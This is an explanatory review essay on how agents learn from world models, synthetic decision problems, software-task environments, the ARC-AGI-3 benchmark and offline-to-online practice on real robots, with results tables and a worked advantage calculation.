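Dreamer 4, in the last line, was the first agent to find diamonds after learning purely from recordings, though it did so in only seven games out of a thousand. The iron pickaxe column is more informative for the argument about self-supervised pretraining. A clone trained from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, and one that started from a network trained to predict video made it in 16.9%. Practice inside the world model then raised this to 29%. Learning to predict the next frame therefore contributed more than practice, although the world model was also trained on the whole dataset, and the clone from scratch only on the stretches relevant to the tasks.

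Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 beat VPT with a hundredth of the data. VPT's clone had learned from 270,000 hours of web video. The comparison is a little unfair to VPT, because it received no instructions about what to do next. A clone without a pretrained world model made a stone pickaxe in 53.8% of games with instructions and 8.8% without them.

Agents still achieve more with live practice. VPT found diamonds and made diamond pickaxes after 194,000 hours of practice. An earlier version of Dreamer needed about 1,400 hours and no human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. But Dreamer used simplified crafting controls, which removed much of the precise mouse work.

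The world model needed few recorded actions. The team trained versions on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the key presses for only some of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model's predictions improved at least 85% as much as they did with all of them. With 10 hours, they improved 53% to 75% as much, depending on the measure. In another test, the model was given actions only from the game's ordinary landscapes, and only unlabelled video of its lava-filled underworld. It still predicted the effects of actions in the underworld about 80% as well as a model trained with every action. As with VPT, a small set of labelled recordings could make a large stock of video usable for training wherever everyone uses the same controls.

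A person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. The model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so an agent could put wood in a chest, walk away and return to find something else there.

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, learned from a broad mixture of real video and games and can generate a wider variety of places than Dreamer 4. But Hafner and colleagues point out that its only controls are camera movement and a single "interact" button, and that models of this type still struggle with the exact behaviour of objects. An agent could practise finding its way around a generated warehouse, but not packing a box there. Dreamer 4's world model also learned from 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could then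 steer an imagined arm to flip a bowl or move a towel. That is closer to what a robot needs, but the researchers did not train a policy in the model and then test it on a real arm.

### Decision problems drawn at random

Some models can learn without real-world data. TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about spreadsheets, learned from artificial tables that a program generated. Zighem and Vie (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, a position paper at an ICML workshop, that researchers should train agents the same way. They write that a program can generate a random Markov decision process as easily as a random table, but that work on general-purpose agents has mostly borrowed its tasks from existing games and robot benchmarks, and nobody has treated the choice of artificial tasks as the main problem.

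In one small example, a program generates an unlimited supply of exercises for training a network. For each exercise, it creates an environment with up to a few dozen states and two to four actions, some predictable and some very noisy, with rewards in a few places. Because the program has all the rules, it can calculate the best policy exactly. It then simulates a limited amount of exploration, shows the network only the results, and trains it to output the best policy.

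The second half of their argument is about the network's input. Other methods feed the network the whole history of its attempts, which gets longer with every episode. In a Markov decision process, a table with one row for each state and action can replace that history. Each row records how often the agent tried the action, the average reward, and how often each state followed. For a five-by-five grid with four actions, the table has 100 rows of 27 numbers, however many episodes the agent has played.

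They tested the trained network on two standard puzzles it had not seen. In GridWorld, an agent walks to a goal. FrozenLake adds holes and slippery ice, so moves often go wrong. The table shows the median number of episodes each method took to settle on a good policy.

| Puzzle | Pretrained network | UCB-VI, which plans with estimated rules | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, 3×3 | 6 | 16 | 469 |
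| GridWorld, 5×5 | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| FrozenLake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

Given fixed recordings of random play, the network did about as well as a conservative offline reinforcement learning method designed for such data. Both learned slowly on FrozenLake, because an agent that moves at random usually falls into a hole before it reaches the goal. With pretraining on synthetic data, the network still needs recordings that cover the states and actions leading to the goal.

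These environments are tiny, and the table of results depends on the agent returning to exactly the same state. A robot's camera never produces the same image twice, so nearly every row would have a count of one or zero. Zighem and Vie suggest describing states by their features, so that a model could use results from similar states, but they expect trouble even in moving from 50 states to 500. They also acknowledge that when exploration is poor, the answer depends mostly on what the random generator made common. An agent trained on random puzzles would not know that cups hold liquid. The proposal replaces the data shortage with the problem of building a suitable generator, and nobody yet has one whose typical output resembles a kitchen.

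### Agents that work in software

Software agents are the strongest challenge to the argument's second premise, that a foundation agent needs interactive data on the scale of the internet. They fix programs, fill in forms and run long computer tasks, but developers built them from models that had learned mostly from text.

After pretraining, developers typically fine-tune the model on recorded attempts at computer tasks and then use reinforcement learning in constructed environments. For a coding agent, an environment is a copy of a real software project with a bug in it, a description of the bug and a set of tests. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. If the tests pass at the end, it gets a reward of 1. A program then restores the original copy for the next attempt. This avoids many of the obstacles to collecting data in hospitals or kitchens, because mistakes don't hurt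 anyone, every action is already text, and a program assigns the rewards.

Published training recipes use few recordings. SWE-Gym, which Pan and colleagues released in 2024, has 2,438 coding tasks. Fine-tuning an open model on fewer than 500 recorded attempts raised its success rate on a standard set of real bug reports by about 14 percentage points. In 2025, John Yang and colleagues produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for SWE-smith, largely by inserting bugs into working code. They fine-tuned a model on about 5,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the number of successful episodes in DROID. DeepSWE, also from 2025, was trained on about 4,500 tasks using only reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, and solved 42% of the bug reports with one try at each. For phone apps, *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) uses a model that explores an app and then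 invents tasks the app can support. This produced about 20,000 tasks in 20 Android apps.

These counts leave out the agents' attempts during reinforcement learning, when a model may try each task many times. They also leave out the text the models were trained on. A model that has read millions of programs, manuals and forum questions about error messages has already learned most of what a coding agent needs. So software agents did need internet-scale data, but very little of it had to be interactive.

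It is less clear how far this extends beyond coding. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives two conditions for automating a field with today's reasoning models. The base model must already have enough knowledge of the field, and the field must provide an exact way to check answers. Coding meets both. Office email meets the first but has no exact check, and handling a wet cup meets neither very well.

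### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether software agents can cope with environments their training did not cover. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels that introduce new complications, and the designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games. They also ran up to a million random moves on each game to make sure that luck alone would not get a player past the introductory level.

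The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people playing for the first time, so it measures how much experience the agent needs. People can solve every game. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Two months later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize lists these later results:

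| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the rise comes from a change in how ARC Prize runs the test. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The newer "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and achieved a perfect score with the adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,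 2026).

Even 62.7% is a large change in six months. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them in its own compact notation, with the positions of objects, the effect of each control and a plan of moves. By this measure it needs less interaction than a person to learn a new game, which is nearly the opposite of the second premise's assumption that agents need a lot of data.

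Models probably had much of the ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests before their scores showed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its parameters. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reports a score of 75.56% with an open model on a single graphics card. The agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and Frieder trained no parameters on the test games.

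Some models score poorly even with notes and programs. ARC Prize's list for October and November also includes Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Something in the training of the strongest models accounts for their higher scores, but the public evidence doesn't show what. The large laboratories don't generally disclose how many environments their models practised in, how many attempts they made, or who built the tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained on the model's release that outsiders know little about how it works.

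They also don't say whether the practice included games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models were trained, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, which were static. A laboratory can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites a Gemini model that used the tests' own number code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. If laboratories did the same with interactive games, the scores would be weaker evidence of generality but stronger evidence that training in manufactured environments works. The foundation says that ARC-AGI-3's games have predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

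### Three objections to video generators

Liu and colleagues hoped that video generators such as Sora and Genie would give agents unlimited worlds to practise in. They also raised three objections to relying on these generators, and results since 2024 are relevant to all three.

Some decisions, such as those in wireless communication and power grid management, can't be represented as video, but that doesn't rule out other kinds of environment. Engineers can simulate a grid from the equations for how current flows, and an agent can cause blackouts in the simulation that nobody could permit on a real grid. Coding agents already practise in environments made of text.

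Predicting the next frame may not produce sensible behaviour, because a realistic video and a good decision are different goals. Dreamer 4 partly confirms this. Its world model chose no actions until the researchers added a policy, and the policy had no goal until the event log supplied rewards. But learning to predict video prepared the agent very well for crafting iron pickaxes, even before any practice. The remaining difficulty is the interface. Dreamer 4's policy outputs key presses and mouse movements, and the version that learned from robot recordings takes different controls, so neither is the single policy for all tasks that Liu and colleagues want.

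The real world is also much more complicated than a simulator, and they would rather have agents learn from the high-level results of actions than from pixels. That idea has worked very well in GPT-6 Astra's notation and in the programs that Zeng and colleagues had models write, both of which describe a game in a few lines and ignore nearly everything on the screen. Dreamer 4 goes partway by predicting compressed frames, but it loses track of small things like the contents of an inventory. A short rule captures everything that matters in a puzzle game, but a short rule for lifting cups, such as "close the gripper, then raise the arm", leaves out the grip force, and a greasy cup falls at 2.9 newtons and stays up at 3.7.

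## Continued learning from the agent's own experience

A robot can learn how hard to grip a greasy cup by gripping one. Liu and colleagues write that developers cannot rely "solely" on imitation or offline reinforcement learning, but developers can still start with those methods and then have the agent practice. Physical Intelligence and AgiBot both do this with their robots. If an agent needs only a few hours of practice per task after learning what it can from old recordings, the shortage of recordings matters much less.

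The usual sequence goes like this:

1. Developers pretrain a policy on a fixed dataset, mostly by imitation and sometimes with offline reinforcement learning as well.
2. They put the policy to work on real robots.
3. They record every attempt and mark whether it succeeded. If a person takes over to prevent or repair a mistake, they record that too.
4. They update the policy on the old and new recordings together.
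5. They send the new version back to the robots and repeat.

Researchers call this offline-to-online training. Developers hope the process will sustain itself, because a better policy makes it worthwhile to deploy more robots, which produce more recordings for further training.

### Why a policy's own mistakes are useful

Physical Intelligence's 2025 announcement of its π\*0.6 model gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that grasps it at the wrong angle will struggle to insert it.

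Suppose the policy grasps the handle badly once in ten attempts, and an expert does so once in a thousand. A hundred more expert demonstrations would probably contain no bad grasps, while a hundred of the policy's own attempts would contain about ten. Apart from the grasp, each new demonstration would mostly repeat what the policy can already do.

But the policy can't learn by copying its own attempts, because it would copy its mistakes too. Developers can add human corrections, as DAgger does. In the version common in robotics, a person watches the robot and takes the controls when it goes wrong. Corrections fix large errors well, but interrupting a robot disrupts what it is doing, operators vary in skill, and a correction does little to make a slow policy faster. Physical Intelligence's researchers gave up on corrections for folding T-shirts because the robot had become nearly as fast as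 the people teaching it.

The agent can instead learn from results, which requires working out which action caused a failure. With the portafilter, the failure appears during insertion, but the mistake was the grasp several seconds earlier.

### Scoring each second of movement

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence does this. A value model looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts how many steps remain until the job is done. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for finishing and a large penalty for failing, so the value of a situation is minus the number of steps left. The score for an action, called its advantage, compares two predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second of movement:

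$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{49} r_{t+i} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the model predicts 2,000 remaining steps when the robot reaches for the portafilter. The score then depends on its prediction a second later:

| What happened | Steps left a second later | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A quick, clean grasp | 1,900 | −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = 50 |
| Ordinary progress | 1,950 | −50 − 1,950 + 2,000 = 0 |
| A grasp at the wrong angle | 2,100 | −50 − 2,100 + 2,000 = −150 |

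The value model gives a bad grasp a low score immediately if it has been trained on enough bad grasps to predict what usually follows them.

The value model learns from what happened after each recorded moment, not from its own later estimates. This avoids two problems in Q-learning, overestimated values for untried actions and long chains of estimates. But the model measures how good a situation is if the robot carries on as it usually has, so it can miss improvements that a good Q-value would find. Amin and colleagues accept this limitation because the method is simple and reliable.

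Next, a program adds a text label to each recorded action. The highest-scoring 40% or so of the actions from practice get "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to predict every action given its label. During deployment, the label is always positive. This resembles asking a Decision Transformer for a high score, except that the label rates one second of movement instead of a whole attempt. Luck can still make the labels misleading, because a careless grasp that happens to work gets a positive one.

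All human corrections get a positive label, on the assumption that the expert was right.

Strictly speaking, this is still offline reinforcement learning, because the engineers retrain the policy on a fixed dataset after the robots collect each batch of attempts. But the dataset grows with each round, and it includes situations the robots reached under the latest policy.

### What practice added

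The company pretrained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, using the same advantage labels, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each job. This offline version did better than the company's standard supervised training. On T-shirts and shorts, it already succeeded nearly as often as the final version.

Practice helped most on the hardest tasks. For espresso and varied laundry, it more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. Even on T-shirts, where the success rate was already high, two rounds of practice increased successes per hour by about half. Training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robots' unaided attempts, gave worse results on T-shirts and shorts.

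The table shows how much practice each job took. The last column assumes that no attempt ran longer than the time limit used in testing.

| Job | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Time limit | Robot-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, two rounds | 600 | 0 | 200 seconds | 33 |
| Espresso, one round | 414 | 429 | 200 seconds | 47 |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 500 seconds | 102 |
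| Box assembly, two rounds | 1,200 | 720 | 600 seconds | 320 |

Practice did not always help immediately. Box assembly slowed after the first round, and then successes per hour doubled in the second. According to the published version of the paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), the computing for each round takes about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. The appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 corrected attempts for this test alongside about 1,000 unaided ones, although Amin and colleagues present the result as learning from unaided practice alone.

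These results come from separate copies of the pretrained model. Each copy practised one job and was tested in the place where it had practised. The study therefore shows how to turn a general model into a reliable specialist, but leaves open whether the general model could improve at every job at once.

### Sixteen robots and one policy

Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for all eight tasks. Four are shop tasks, such as restocking a freezer. The other four are brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which take three to five minutes each.

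The work began with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model and 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were demonstrations. The rest were successful and failed runs of earlier policies, plus 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Roughly a third of the data showed failure, which is very unusual for a robot dataset.

The learning method extends implicit Q-learning. For each situation, the model keeps a range of possible values instead of a single number, and it uses a more cautious value when the range is wide. During practice on the long jobs, this scored 0.91, against 0.78 for the single-number version. During the offline stage, the critic looks 300 actions ahead on the long jobs, which shortens the chain of estimates much as Park and colleagues' multi-step updates do. Looking that far ahead worked less well during practice, perhaps because the new recordings splice the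 robot's movements together with the operator's.

The 16 robots then practised for four hours, producing about 60 hours of recordings. Each attempt typically reached the training computers within 41 seconds, and each updated policy reached the robots within another 38 seconds.

| Training | New robot-hours | Four shop tasks | Four long jobs | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
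| Human corrections added | about 60 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Physical Intelligence's method | about 120 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Offline stage only | 0 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Offline stage, then practice | about 60 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 95% average mixes two measures. On the shop tasks, it is the share of attempts that succeeded. On the long jobs, people scored each step as 1, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, or 0, and averaged the scores. A score of 0.91 is therefore an average over steps, not the share of teas that came out right. If a job has seven steps and each independently goes wrong 9% of the time, only about half of the attempts will be flawless.

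The comparison also favours the team's own method. Its offline stage used 316 hours of earlier attempts and deliberate failures that the rival methods did not get, and the team itself adapted Physical Intelligence's method to handle eight jobs at once. Still, the offline stage beat both rivals without any new practice. This suggests that collectors who discard failed attempts are wasting much of the data they pay for.

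Practice also improved the agent beyond what offline training achieved. On the long jobs, the offline stage raised the score by 0.11 using about 240 hours of extra old recordings, and practice then raised it by another 0.12 using about 45 hours. An hour of the current policy's own attempts therefore seems to help as much as several hours of old recordings, although the offline gain came partly from the change of learning method.

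Practice also produces recordings much faster than teleoperation. Each robot recorded about 3.75 hours in a four-hour session, because every attempt counted, compared with 36 minutes a day at the busy station in AgiBot's data factory. The practice recordings mostly show a robot working without an operator, but this kind of learning can use recordings that aren't expert demonstrations.

### Improving at tasks the robot didn't practise

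A foundation agent will need an enormous amount of practice if every new task requires its own. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on some tasks also improves others. They ran all their experiments in simulation, mainly on a benchmark in which a robot arm picks up household objects in different rooms. The starting policy, again π0.5, succeeded about 30% of the time on this benchmark.

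They compared three ways of using practice:

- **Copying successes.** The policy learns by behaviour cloning from its own successful attempts and ignores the failures.
- **A critic that chooses.** The policy stays as it was. A critic learns from all the attempts, and whenever the robot has to act, the policy proposes 32 movements and the critic picks the best.
- **A critic that trains.** The critic's ratings also change the policy, making highly rated movements more likely.

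Each policy made 20 attempts per task in each round, usually for ten rounds. The number of training tasks ranged from 1 to 144, where a task is one object in one room.

All three methods improved on the starting policy on the tasks the robot practised. With several tasks, the critic that trains beat copying successes by 43 to 50 percentage points, and the critic that chooses beat it by 15 to 21.

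After practising a single task, the robot's policies got worse at picking up objects they had not practised on. As the number of tasks grew, the methods with critics began to improve on unfamiliar tasks too. At best, they gained 58 points over the starting policy with familiar objects in new rooms and 39 points with new objects, while copying successes gained much less.

The likely reason is that copying a successful grasp teaches the policy one movement that worked, while a critic also learns from grasps that failed. What a critic learns when grippers close above a spatula's thin handle and miss it also applies to a knife. The results fit this explanation. When the critic only chose between movements and the policy stayed the same, practice with a spatula improved knife grasping more than practice with a box did, so the improvement must have come from the critic. Copying successes showed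 no such pattern.

This comparison may be unfair to copying, which updated the whole model, while training with the critic updated only the part that produces movements. Copying therefore had more opportunity to damage what the model had learned in pretraining. In a test with 64 tasks, copying left the model 10.6 points below the starting policy on new objects when it updated the whole model, and still 2.2 points below when it updated only the movement part.

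Further training can make a policy worse, even with a critic. On wine bottles, which resemble few of the practice objects, the policy trained with a critic ended with a success rate of 12%, well below the starting policy. When the critic was used only to choose movements, the success rate rose from 24% to 44% after soap dispensers and salt shakers were added to the practice tasks. This method can only select from movements that the pretrained policy proposes, which limits how much better or worse than that policy it can do. It is also slower, since choosing among 32 movements takes about half a second instead of 0.15 seconds.

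The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Practising with one kind of object in 16 rooms barely helped with new objects, but practising with eight objects, each in one room, helped with both new objects and new rooms. Korniak and colleagues suggest this is because new objects require new ways of grasping, while a new room mostly changes what the robot sees.

Transfer also has limits. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks have less in common, practising up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on others, and a critic trained on 64 tasks gave little help with new ones. It started ahead of a critic trained from scratch, but lost its lead after one round and then fell behind.

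One of the LIBERO experiments is relevant to whether agents can be trained solely by imitation and offline reinforcement learning. With the same number of attempts and amount of computing, many short rounds of practice and updating worked modestly better than one large batch followed by one long update, though the gain levelled off. Since the amount of data was the same, the benefit came from collecting it with a policy that was updated along the way.

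### What practice still depends on

All three studies began with large models that had already learned by imitation. Korniak and colleagues chose tasks on which the starting policy succeeded reasonably often, because a method that learns from success needs some successes to learn from. At a success rate of 30%, 20 attempts will almost certainly include at least one success. At 1%, there is an 82% chance that they include none. A robot that had to learn a completely new skill by practice would face the same problem. Human corrections can help it reach its first successes, but these corrections are a form of demonstration.

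The tasks are also few or similar. Physical Intelligence's model practised folding laundry, making coffee and assembling boxes, Wang and colleagues' policy practised eight tasks, and Korniak and colleagues' 144 tasks all involved picking something up. Neither real-robot study tested whether practising some tasks improves performance on others.

People also have to stay involved throughout, judging each result, resetting the scene and stepping in when the robot gets into trouble. In one eight-hour run, Wang and colleagues' 16 robots made 1,604 attempts, or one every 18 seconds across the fleet. Software agents avoid most of this work. Amin and colleagues suggest automating more of it for robots, but their own system still needs human labels, corrections and resets.

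The robots must also be allowed to fail. This does little harm when they spill tea, but it rules out learning this way in hospitals or on power grids. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing explicit to keep a robot safe while it learns.

### How many hours a new job takes

Wang and colleagues' robots practised for about 7.5 hours per job, and most of Physical Intelligence's specialists needed between 30 and 100 hours. These amounts are small compared with the years of recordings discussed earlier. GEN-1, with much more pretraining, needed about one hour per job.

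Preparing for each job took much longer than practicing it. Wang and colleagues' 336.6 hours of demonstrations come to 42 hours per job, on top of what π0.5 had already learned. At that rate, a thousand jobs would need 42,000 hours of demonstrations, twice the total of public robot data, but only 7,500 hours of practice. Practice therefore takes less time than making a policy competent, and the more it transfers between jobs, the less of it each job needs. Korniak and colleagues' largest experiment involved 43,200 attempts for the methods with critics. If each took 20 seconds, they would take 240 hours in total, or 15 hours on 16 real robots, not counting resets.

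If robots become common, their ordinary work could produce far more recordings than anyone now collects. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would record about 29 million hours a year and close Goldberg's gap in about 30 years. Much of that data would be as repetitive as Ambi's parcel recordings, and the useful part would shrink as the robots improved. At the 12 or 13 attempts an hour that Wang and colleagues' robots managed, a policy that fails one attempt in 20 makes a mistake every couple of hours, while one that fails one attempt in a thousand makes a mistake about every 80 hours. A single robot would learn very slowly from such rare mistakes, but a fleet of a thousand would still make about a dozen an hour.
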